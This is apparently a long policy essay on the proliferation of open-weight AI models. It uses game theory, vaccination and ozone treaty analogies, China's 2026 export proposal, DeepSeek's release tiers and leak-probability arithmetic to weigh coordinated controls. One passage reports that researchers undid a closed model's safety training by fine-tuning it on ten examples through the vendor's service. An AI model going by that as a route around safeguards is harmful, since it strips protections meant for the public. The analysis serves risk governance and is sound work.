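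The evidence in *The Open-Weight Paradox* shows that people evade controls, but it doesn't show that restrictions on models increase harm. Chip smuggling gets around controls on chips and is little evidence of which models people choose. Hugging Face grew to two million models while most were free to download, so restrictions can't explain much of that growth. Gomes also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. An organisation could count towards that 69% even if only a few employees were suspected of breaking the rules, so the figure doesn't show how many obeyed.

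In the previous section's formula for the fraction of incidents that remain, 1 − b(1 − se), s is the share of blocked attempts that move to a foreign model, so it can't exceed 1. Displacement can therefore cancel the benefit of blocking, but it can't reverse it unless the foreign model is more effective than the domestic one (e above 1).

That changes if people make more attempts after they switch. An attacker with a private copy doesn't have to worry about bans or monitoring, and may pay far less. If each blocked attempt that moves abroad turns into k attempts there, the fraction becomes 1 − b(1 − sek). In the earlier example, where 80% of blocked attempts moved to a model that was 70% as effective, safeguards would increase the number of incidents if k were above about 1.8. With k at 2, incidents would rise from 2 a year before the safeguards to 2.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro's low cost makes such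 an increase conceivable, but attackers also need time and targets, and none of these sources measures how their behaviour changes when they switch.

Gomes's argument about the loss of information is stronger. Anthropic was able to disclose the suspected Chinese state campaign of 2025 because the hackers were using its service. If they had run a private copy of an open-weight model, the first sign might have been the break-ins. When a safeguard pushes an attacker to such a model, investigators lose a source of evidence, even if the attacker becomes less effective.

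Restrictions can also push away legitimate users. After the shutdown in June, the French consultancy inno3 warned that an administrative decision could cut off any organisation relying on a closed model under US jurisdiction. If a company moves to a Chinese open-weight model for this reason, its business supports a developer with weaker safeguards, and American rules can no longer protect or influence the company as a customer.

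Gomes also argues that restricting weights doesn't address the underlying weakness, because people can retrain closed models too. In one study, researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can screen retraining requests or close the service, while the publisher of an open-weight model can't stop people from retraining copies already on their own machines.

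Gomes proposes building safeguards into the chips that run models instead of restricting the weights. For example, the hardware could record large training runs or limit unverified computing jobs. People could then download models freely while authorities kept some oversight of how they used them. Gomes acknowledges that this would not cover chips already in use. A country acting alone would also still face attackers who used unmodified chips abroad.

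Gomes's intermediate option is to restrict access while offering a monitored alternative. Fable 5 returned under a similar arrangement, in which Opus 4.8 answers requests that the classifier blocks and vetted defenders can use Mythos 5. Such arrangements give legitimate users less reason to leave. Gomes accepts that people who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere, and these people include the attackers the restrictions are meant to stop.

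## Whether each country gains from its own restraint

Border controls do little to stop the spread of published weights, so a country's risk depends heavily on what developers elsewhere publish. In Janssen and Bar-Yam's epidemic model, a region that lets cases rise suffers the harm itself. Each region therefore has its own reasons to control the disease, and the main obstacle is that neither trusts the other to do the same. By contrast, a country whose developers publish a capable AI model can gain revenue, influence and outside research, while much of the harm may fall on people abroad.

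### Two small games

Suppose two countries can each publish a dangerous model or hold it back. Publishing gives a country a benefit of 3, in whatever unit it uses to add up money, influence and security.

In one version, each release costs both countries 2. The table shows the outcomes, with country A's result first.

| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A publishes | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

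If B holds back, A gets 1 by publishing and 0 by holding back. If B publishes, A gets −1 by publishing and −2 by holding back. A does better by publishing either way, and so does B. Both therefore publish and each gets −1, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by publishing.

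Now suppose that any release costs both countries 4, but a second release adds no further harm.

| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| A publishes | −1, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A should too, since publishing would gain it 3 but cause it 4 in damage. If B publishes, A suffers the damage either way, so it does better to publish and gain the 3. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes. Either both countries hold back or both publish, and neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

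In the epidemic example too, a region does best to accept a few cases if its neighbour has them, and to stay at zero if its neighbour also has none.

The two games differ in how much damage a country does to itself by publishing first. If that damage is greater than the gain, the country wants to hold back as long as others do. If it is smaller, the country publishes even when it trusts everyone else to hold back.

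### How much trust restraint requires

In the assurance game, publishing gives A a payoff of −1 whatever B does. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back gives A an average of −4(1 − p), which is better than −1 only if p is above 3/4. A government that is 70% sure of its rival's restraint should therefore publish, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

A needs more confidence in each of the other countries when more of them are able to publish, because a single release causes the full harm. If five other countries decide independently, A has to be about 94% sure that each will hold back. With ten, it has to be about 97% sure. Rivalry also raises the threshold. In the two-country case, it goes from 75% to 80% if a country that holds back alone also loses 1 in influence to the country that publishes. Talks between governments could help by raising this confidence,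 but they would not resolve a prisoner's dilemma unless they also changed what each side gains.

### Which game fits AI

The assurance game fits a capability that becomes available to everyone once anyone publishes it. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, another model with the same hacking capabilities would have given attackers little they couldn't already download.

Real models are rarely exact substitutes, though. A later model might be weaker overall but have a skill that earlier models lack. It might also cost far less to run, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did compared with GLM-5.2, and a lower price may lead people to attempt misuse more often. The more harm each release adds, the closer the situation moves back to the prisoner's dilemma.

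Publishing a model stronger than any yet published counts as a new first release. Countries therefore face the same choice every few months, and their decision can change as models become more dangerous. If the gain from publishing stays at 3 while the damage at home from a first release grows from 2 to 4, a country that used to publish regardless of what others did will start to prefer mutual restraint.

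In this calculation, a country counts only the damage it suffers itself. If a release does 20 units of damage worldwide but only 2 of them in the publishing country, that country publishes because it earns 3. Countries without leading developers bear part of the other 18 and have no release of their own to withhold in return.

### What vaccination agreements show

Governments face a similar problem with vaccines, since one country's vaccination also protects its neighbours. Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, asked when countries would cooperate without being forced to. They adapted a theory the economist Scott Barrett and others developed for environmental treaties. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

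The main example has 15 identical countries and a disease with an R0 of 5, so vaccinating 80% of people would stop local spread. Vaccination gets more expensive as coverage rises, and 80% coverage costs about five times as much as 20%. Each country first decides whether to join a coalition. The members then choose the coverage that minimises their combined costs of vaccination and illness, while each outsider minimises its own.

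The more countries join a coalition, the more its members vaccinate. But outsiders receive fewer infected travellers without paying for the extra vaccination, and a member of a large coalition saves money by leaving. The only stable coalition had three of the 15 countries.

The prisoner's dilemma above gives a similar result. Suppose 15 countries can each earn 3 from a release that costs every country 2. Two countries that agree to count the damage to each other will hold back, because each release would earn the pair 3 and cost it 4. If one leaves the agreement, the other also publishes, so the country that left ends up 1 worse off. With three members, a country that leaves gains 1, because the remaining two still hold back. The agreement therefore stops at two members, and the other 13 countries publish.

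In the assurance game with 15 countries, by contrast, an agreement among all 15 holds without outside enforcement, because a country that broke it would gain 3 and lose 4. But if only 14 agree and the fifteenth publishes, the members would give up 3 each and still suffer the full damage. At best they would gain some time, if the fifteenth country's developers were months behind. Disease eradication has the same weakness. *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis* points out that a single country that doesn't eliminate the disease prevents eradication.

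A systematic review, *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, describes two situations as the most likely in practice. In one, each country will eliminate a disease only if convinced that all the others will do the same rather than free-ride. In the other, eradication would benefit the world as a whole but not the last country, so the others have to offer it a reward or threaten a penalty. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic study of COVID-19, likewise concludes that governments need to cooperate, not just coordinate, because one country's relaxed controls can harm all the rest.

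Klepac and colleagues tested one such penalty by letting the coalition restrict travel to and from non-member countries, at a cost to both sides. A coalition would use the restrictions only if it had at least ten members when they were expensive, or at least six when they were cheap. With this threat available, an agreement among all 15 countries became stable, and the coalition never had to restrict travel.

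The threat was believable because travel limits protect the members as well as punishing the outsider. An AI agreement has no equally good threat, because blocking an outsider's published model would protect members very little. Attackers can get around the block or work from abroad. Members would have to threaten something else, such as cutting off chips or trade, which would be costly for them and provide little direct protection.

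A different problem arises when infection costs some countries more than others. In another simulation by Klepac and colleagues, the cost of infection varied from 1 to 15 across eight countries. When each country acted alone, the country with the lowest cost vaccinated nobody. The one with the highest cost vaccinated more than 80% of its people but still had cases, because infections kept arriving from its neighbours. Under full cooperation, coverage in the lowest-cost country rose to more than 30%. That left the two countries with the lowest costs worse off, but the others saved enough to compensate them.

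Compensation could also work for AI. Suppose any release does 5 units of harm to country A and only 2 to country B, a second release adds no harm, and publishing still brings the publisher a benefit of 3. B publishes whether or not A does, and ends at 1. A then publishes too and ends at −2. If A instead holds back and pays B 1.5 to do the same, A ends at −1.5 and B at 1.5, so both are better off. The payment could take the form of chips or access to closed models.

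Two further details of the vaccination study limit the comparison with Janssen and Bar-Yam. In the 15-country example, even full cooperation did not eliminate the disease, because getting rid of the last cases cost more than it saved. Klepac and colleagues also assume that countries must keep vaccinating after elimination, whereas the regions in Janssen and Bar-Yam's model can drop their border measures once both reach zero.

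They also point out that a country that vaccinates protects its own people even if no other country does, whereas a country that stops emitting chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, gets no thicker ozone layer overhead unless nearly every other country stops too. Withholding model weights is more like stopping those emissions. When American developers keep their own weights private, American hospitals are no safer from misuse of GLM-5.3. A country's restraint protects it only while nobody else has published an equivalent model, so the epidemic premise that each region gains from its own control is weak for published models.

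### What China gains from open models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China's incentives matter most. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) proposes five explanations and notes that several may apply at once.

Chinese developers publish their models' weights partly because they are short of computing power. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that companies with few chips find it hard to serve users and train their next model at the same time. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve a Chinese model and run it on their own machines, and it lets Chinese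 chipmakers adapt their products to the model. American chip controls may therefore slow Chinese developers while giving them more reason to publish the models they train.

Openness also helps Chinese companies win foreign customers. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said that the success of DeepSeek's R1 model persuaded his company not to keep its flagship model closed. He also said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Zhipu could enter the American market only with an open model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the strategy as giving the weights away to sell the technology around them and profit from the dependency.

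The Chinese state gains influence from published model weights. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Cheung and Wang. They quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept the accompanying technical standards and rules. Cheung and Wang also argue that having the weights lets Chinese government and military users run models offline on classified data. That is a weaker reason to publish, since a developer could give the weights to the government privately.

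Some of these gains depend on how each company releases its models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and can serve many users itself, offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing the weights of its top models, but asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Open release is therefore partly a business decision, and it could change without any new law.

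### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster reasons that the Chinese government could stop these releases if it wanted to, so it has evidently not considered the risk unacceptable. One explanation, which a senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang in an interview, is that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. This argument suggests that the releases do little damage in China, but it is less convincing for criminals, who don't need a country's computing power. GLM-5.3, for example, which Z.ai published after that interview, fits on three data-centre chips.

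Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a ban, because the state already watches the platforms where dissidents could reach large numbers of people. He thinks officials are more likely to change their minds in response to a serious cyber threat to China or a demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon. A Chinese model that caused a catastrophe abroad could also hurt China by damaging its reputation, and he compares this to the blame China received over COVID-19.

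Officials in Beijing may also think it is safe to wait. If American models are about six months ahead, new dangers will probably appear in those models first, and the officials could then block the next Chinese release. But the safeguards on closed American models may hide a danger until an open-weight model has the same ability.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and sharing (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Webster reads this as an unresolved tension, not an unconditional endorsement of open weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* adds that the Chinese term for open source is vague enough for the government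 to stop supporting open models without abandoning the slogan. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, had already warned that state support might not last.

### The export proposal of October 2026

Some Chinese scholars want limits on what developers may publish. Cheung and Wang describe three levels of control proposed by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to register it. Frontier technology would face export controls and security assessments, and developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities.

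The government's own proposal would restrict publication much less. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The list would exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters have to register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad.

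A commerce ministry spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that China would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The spokesperson said this technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger China and the rest of the world if non-state actors obtained it. Exporting technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities would require a licence. But companies that make AI technology open source would get licences automatically, almost as soon as they applied. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app or a hosted service would not count as exporting the technology.

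The proposal thus acknowledges that some AI capabilities could harm China itself, which an assurance game requires. Its treatment of general-purpose models is less clear. A model like GLM-5.3 can find vulnerabilities and help write malicious code, but it can also do a great deal of harmless work. If officials classify such a model as restricted technology, its developer can expect an automatic licence to publish it, but if they classify it as banned technology, the developer can't export it at all.

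### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing serious risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company says it will keep publishing model weights, but it now approves their publication separately from its hosted service, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

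For each kind of risk, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore still face strict conditions because of its hacking ability. 程 (2026) sets out the three levels in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
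| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards that preferably survive publication, tests without outer safeguards, and approval by the company's ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Red-line analysis must show a documented safety margin |

A red line here is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable whatever other developers do. All models that it plans to publish undergo tests without the filters that protect its hosted service, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

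The policy is stricter than a promise to publish everything, but DeepSeek enforces it itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and teams. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. 刘 questions whether AI companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

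### How comparison ties developers to the least cautious one

The lenient treatment of L1 models follows the logic of the assurance game. If a stronger model is already public, withholding a weaker one gives up its benefits and may prevent very little harm. The reasoning is similar in the October export proposal, which excludes technology that is already public, and in Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks.

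The trouble appears when every developer applies the same rule. Suppose four developers are willing to publish models with hacking scores of up to 40, 50, 55 and 80. Once the fourth publishes a model that scores 80, the other three can publish anything below 80 as L1, so their original limits no longer matter. The result would have been the same if those three had set their limits at 20.

Adding developers makes this more likely even if none of them is reckless. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of publishing a given capability this year, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. Once one has published it, all of them can treat releasing weaker models as adding little risk.

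GLM-5.3, for example, can build complete cyberattacks without human help. As long as it is the strongest open-weight model for such attacks, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one without a red-line analysis for that risk. L1 therefore means only that a model adds little danger beyond that of the strongest open-weight model, so an L1 model may still be unsafe.

The closed models used for comparison also change. When they improve, a model that would have been L3 in April may be L2 by December, although it is just as dangerous. The red-line analysis limits this problem because L2 models have to pass it too, though L1 models do not.

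Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Ten models that each fall just below the strongest one may together offer attackers more skills, lower prices and more ways to avoid detection. According to 程, DeepSeek records both how much a release adds to existing risk and how much it contributes to the accumulated total. This could address the problem if the company is willing to hold back an L1 model because of the total. A firmer solution would be to apply the red lines at every level, so that a dangerous release by one developer did not excuse the others. However, a cautious developer would then sometimes have to withhold a model while its competitors offered something stronger.

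### The American case for leading in open models

Many Americans who favour open models reason the same way about countries. A writer in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argued in August 2026 that export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads when innovation spreads through open-weight releases around the world. The writer asked whether the United States will remain the central platform for AI innovation, adoption and standards, and opposed simply shutting down American open models. Hedlin adds a safety argument, summed up in the title of her article, that American leadership on open-weight models is key to global AI safety.

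In the assurance game, this is a sensible response to a rival that already publishes. If people abroad will use open-weight models anyway, the United States loses customers and influence by offering none. Defenders would also gain from American open-weight models, including Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate its break-in.

The argument works best for American models that are no more dangerous than the Chinese ones already available. Amazon's Ergo fits that description for general abilities, since Raschka put it further behind the best closed models than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. But to lead on cyber abilities rather than just keep up, American companies would have to publish a model stronger than GLM-5.3, and attackers would get that ability months earlier than they otherwise might.

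Such a release would also loosen the conditions on Chinese releases. Under its policy, DeepSeek compares its models with the strongest open-weight model available, so a more capable American release would let it publish more capable models as L1.

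## Whether coordinated control can bring the risk to zero

Governments may be unable to bring the risk of AI misuse to zero even if they all want restraint. In Janssen and Bar-Yam's epidemic model, two regions that act together bring cases to zero and can then drop their border measures. This works because each infection ends when the patient recovers or dies, and the disease disappears if nobody else has caught it by then. A published AI model doesn't expire, so governments that stop every new release still face the risk from earlier ones.

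### Why old releases stay in the stock

The stock at the end of a year is whatever remains of the previous year's stock plus what arrived during the year:

Sₜ = (1 − d) × Sₜ₋₁ + Nₜ

S is the stock, N is the number of new arrivals and d is the share of the old stock that disappears in a year. For an illness that lasts about a week, d is practically 1.

For published weights, d is close to 0 because some people will keep their copies and can upload them again if hosting sites delete the model. Others will wipe theirs to free up space, but this doesn't remove the remaining copies. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this "irreversible proliferation".

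Suppose developers worldwide publish four models a year that can do some dangerous task, and none of these models disappears. The table compares an agreement that starts before the first release with one that starts two years later. Both stop every release from then on.

| End of year | No agreement | Agreement from year 1 | Agreement from year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
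| 3 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 8 |

The late agreement keeps 12 models from being published by the end of year 5, but the first eight are still available. Even if a tenth of them vanished each year, about six would be left, and an attacker needs only one.

Zero risk is therefore possible only for capabilities that no published model has yet. It is too late to prevent the spread of what GLM-5.3 can do, but an agreement could still cover abilities that only closed models have. The diffusion lag, currently about three to seven months, is too short for governments to negotiate about each ability separately. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI and set the next round for November, a wait that would take up a large part of the lag. Governments would have to agree in advance which test results stop a developer from publishing a model.

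### How the cost of a capability falls

An agreement also has to cover everyone who could train a dangerous model, and that group grows as training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues express a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. The first conversion depends on hardware and the second on training methods, and both improve over time.

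A given level of performance costs less each year, so more organisations can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Developers with the largest budgets therefore stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, while others reach the same capabilities later.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys for AI doubles about every two years, and that better methods halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

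Their examples of actual costs are close to that. The cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 a year.

These figures are several years old, and most concern image recognition. Gomes's more recent estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year agrees with the hardware part of the calculation, but training methods may improve at a different rate for today's models. Pilz and colleagues note that a large training run also takes skilled researchers and sophisticated engineering, so the number of capable developers may grow more slowly than the falling cost suggests.

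Still, an agreement among the few largest developers can keep covering the newest capabilities while older ones spread beyond its members. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these developers helps with the most severe risks, "at least for a time". How much the spread of older capabilities matters depends on the capability. In cybersecurity, leading developers can use stronger models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. In biology, attackers may have a lasting advantage, so a model good enough to help make a dangerous pathogen may stay dangerous however far the leading developers advance.

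### The chance that at least one developer slips

Suppose n developers have a dangerous model, and each has a probability q of releasing or leaking it in a given year. The chance that a single developer does neither is 1 − q. If the developers are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of six developers has an independent 5% chance (q) of a release or leak each year, the chance of at least one is 26% a year. If an agreement cuts q to 1%, that yearly chance falls to 6%, and the average wait for the first release or leak grows from about 4 years to about 17. But if the number of developers then grows to 30, each still at 1%, the yearly chance returns to 26%. To keep it at 6%, the agreement would have to cut q to 0.2%.

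The number of organisations able to train a given capability could grow quickly. Suppose training it costs $1 billion today, which six organisations can afford, and 30 can afford $100 million. If the cost falls by a factor of 3.6 a year, it will reach $100 million in about 22 months, and all 30 could then afford it. The numbers of organisations and the values of q are invented, and nobody has measured q.

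The calculation also assumes that developers leak independently, but real developers affect each other. If all six used the same flawed security software and could only leak together, the yearly chance of a leak would be 5%. If at most one of them could leak in any year, the chances would add up to 30%. The independent case is close to the top of that range, so shared causes are more likely to lower the figure than to raise it.

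Developers also differ in how careful they are. If five of them have a 1% chance and the sixth has a 20% chance, the combined chance is 24%, nearly as high as with six developers at 5%. The least careful developer then accounts for most of the risk, and making the other five more careful would reduce the total only slightly. An agreement that leaves out one such developer could fail even if every member complies.

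### Smallpox, the ozone layer and verification

Members of an agreement may also cheat, and thieves may steal models from members that comply. The international campaign to eradicate smallpox and the treaty that protects the ozone layer dealt with similar problems.

Several features of smallpox helped health workers find every case. Infected people developed a distinctive rash, so search teams could go from house to house with a picture of it and ask whether anyone had seen a case. People rarely spread the virus before they had symptoms, and no animal carried it. Countries where the disease had been common had to go at least two years without a case before an international commission would certify them as free of smallpox.

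Laboratories still held the smallpox virus after natural cases had fallen to zero. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox, probably because the virus had escaped from a laboratory in her building. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the eradication campaign, secretly developed the virus as a weapon. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of it in a storage room at a US government research campus near Washington. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep official stocks.

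Destroying every smallpox sample might not be enough either. In 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta described rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by post. They worked from a published genetic sequence, and the sequence for smallpox is public too. Similarly, if every copy of a dangerous AI model disappeared, the published research on how to train one would remain, and training one would get cheaper each year.

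The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, dealt with cheating more directly. It required countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

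Foreign scientists could detect this violation without entering China because CFC-11 spreads through the air. The world also had time to respond because each tonne adds only a little damage. The gas stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years on average, so its d in the stock formula is only about 2% a year, but a few years of illegal production delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly. Publishing a single AI model, by contrast, can make a capability available to everyone who wants it.

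Some violations of an AI agreement would be even easier to detect than CFC-11 emissions. A developer that publishes a model's weights does so openly, so that people can download them. But other governments would learn of the violation at the same time as attackers got the model. To prevent publication, those governments would have to know beforehand that the developer had trained a dangerous model and planned to publish it.

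Inspectors have some chance of detecting large training runs, because these take thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A stolen copy of a model gives them no comparable sign, nothing like a rash or an airborne gas. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original, and an attacker can run them on a few rented machines. Inspectors may learn of the theft only when somebody uses the model.

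### The case for coordinated control

Even if coordination cannot bring the risk to zero, the case for it can still be strong. An agreement may delay a dangerous release by years, and governments are in an unusually good position to reach one now. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so an agreement between the two countries would cover nearly everyone who can currently introduce a new capability.

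Early action is more valuable because the number of developers is growing. In the next table, that number rises from 6 to 30 over five years, and an agreement lowers each developer's yearly chance of releasing or leaking a dangerous model from 5% to 1%.

| Year | Developers | Chance of a release by the end of the year, no agreement | The same, with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 26% | 6% |
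| 2 | 9 | 54% | 14% |
| 3 | 13 | 76% | 25% |
| 4 | 20 | 91% | 38% |
| 5 | 30 | 98% | 54% |

With an agreement, the chance of a release passes 50% in the fifth year instead of the second. The agreement doesn't prevent a release forever, but the delay of about three years is far longer than the current lag of open-weight models. The agreement also raises the chance of no release within five years from 2% to 46%.

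Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out a detailed plan for this kind of control in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and argue that even rival states share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small "rogue" states. This element of their strategy, which they call nonproliferation, has three parts.

- **Compute security.** Governments keep track of high-end AI chips and stop people from smuggling them. They can monitor shipments, count the chips in data centres and require chips that report their location.
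- **Information security.** Developers protect the weights of their most advanced models from thieves and from their own employees.
- **AI security.** Companies build in safeguards that detect and prevent malicious use. The comparison is with firms that make DNA to order and screen their orders for known pathogens.

The plan relies most on chips because they are physical objects that governments can track, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Files are harder to track because anyone can copy them. Advanced chip production is also concentrated in a few places, notably Taiwan. A government that knows where the chips are can find out who is able to train a large model, and can ask for tests before the developer releases it.

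Each part of the plan would lower a different quantity in the calculation. Chip tracking limits the number of developers, n. Protecting the weights lowers the part of q that comes from theft. Safeguards reduce misuse of closed models but do little once a model's weights are public, so the plan still needs rules on publishing weights. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that open-weight AI increases the risk from malicious users and call for careful policies on such models.

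The plan is also attractive because it doesn't require the superpowers to trust each other in everything. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to restrain each other's most ambitious projects by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, while cooperating against terrorists. But the two aims can conflict, because a government may not want to tell a rival where its chips are if that rival is threatening to attack its data centres.

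Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the technical measures are easier than the political ones. Adding a location feature to a chip is a well-defined engineering task. It is much harder to get countries to enforce export controls, report suspicious shipments to their allies and verify that the owners of obsolete chips have taken them out of use. This verification becomes more important as training methods improve, because older chips can then train models that once required new ones.

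The policy researcher Helen Toner has argued against making nonproliferation the main answer to misuse and would put more effort into adaptation. But delaying the spread of a capability also helps adaptation, since defenders can prepare for it only while attackers don't have it.

### What control would cost

Chip tracking is least intrusive when only a few enormous data centres matter. Suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes 10,000 H200 chips today, and that better methods halve this number every nine months. In less than three years, training it would take fewer than 760 chips, roughly the level at which the American rule of November 2026 on remote access begins to apply. In five years, it would take about 100. To control that capability, inspectors would by then have to watch universities, hospitals and ordinary companies.

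Governments could also use these controls for surveillance. A government could use location reports from chips to track political opponents or business rivals, and the identity checks and request logs that catch terrorists would also expose journalists and dissidents. Under an international agreement, some of this information might go to foreign governments. The agreement could limit who sees the data and how long they keep it, but people would have to trust governments to respect those limits, including governments that already monitor their citizens closely.

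Controlling publication would also leave the most capable models with a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Pilz and colleagues point out that early leaders may entrench their position through economies of scale and products that become more useful as more people use them. A ban on strong open-weight models would remove one of the main sources of competition. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 showed that one government's decision can cut off users everywhere, and an agreement between the two leading AI powers would leave those users with even fewer alternatives.

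Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about concentrated power. They warn that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might use it to set up a surveillance state that nobody could overthrow. Their answer is that rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain such control. That would protect other superpowers more than small countries or the citizens of the superpower making the attempt.

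The lost benefits are harder to estimate, but we can calculate how large they could be before an agreement stopped being worthwhile. The agreement lowers the chance of a release from 26% to 6% a year, or about 20 percentage points. If keeping models private costs the world $10 billion a year in lost uses, the agreement is worthwhile only if a release would do more than about $50 billion in damage. Even this overstates the agreement's value, because it counts delayed releases as prevented.

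Ordinary cybercrime tools might not meet that standard, especially since many are already public. A model that helped people cause a pandemic could easily meet it. The case for coordinated control is therefore strongest for a narrow set of capabilities that could do extreme damage and that nobody has yet published. A narrow agreement would also leave most open-weight models unrestricted, so fewer benefits would be lost and inspectors would have fewer people to watch. Developers would still have to show that a general-purpose model lacked the forbidden abilities, and some useful models would fail that test.

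### Where the United States and China stand

China and the United States have begun to discuss AI risks but have not agreed to limit what developers may publish. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments made the dialogue official. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a separate channel is for communicating about incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", because Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI".

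Neither statement defined an incident. Before the next round, 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reported that someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side expected progress on concrete issues. The writer, whose name in English is Yuyuan Tantian, is a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It listed three topics:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't
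- how to bring more countries into the discussion.

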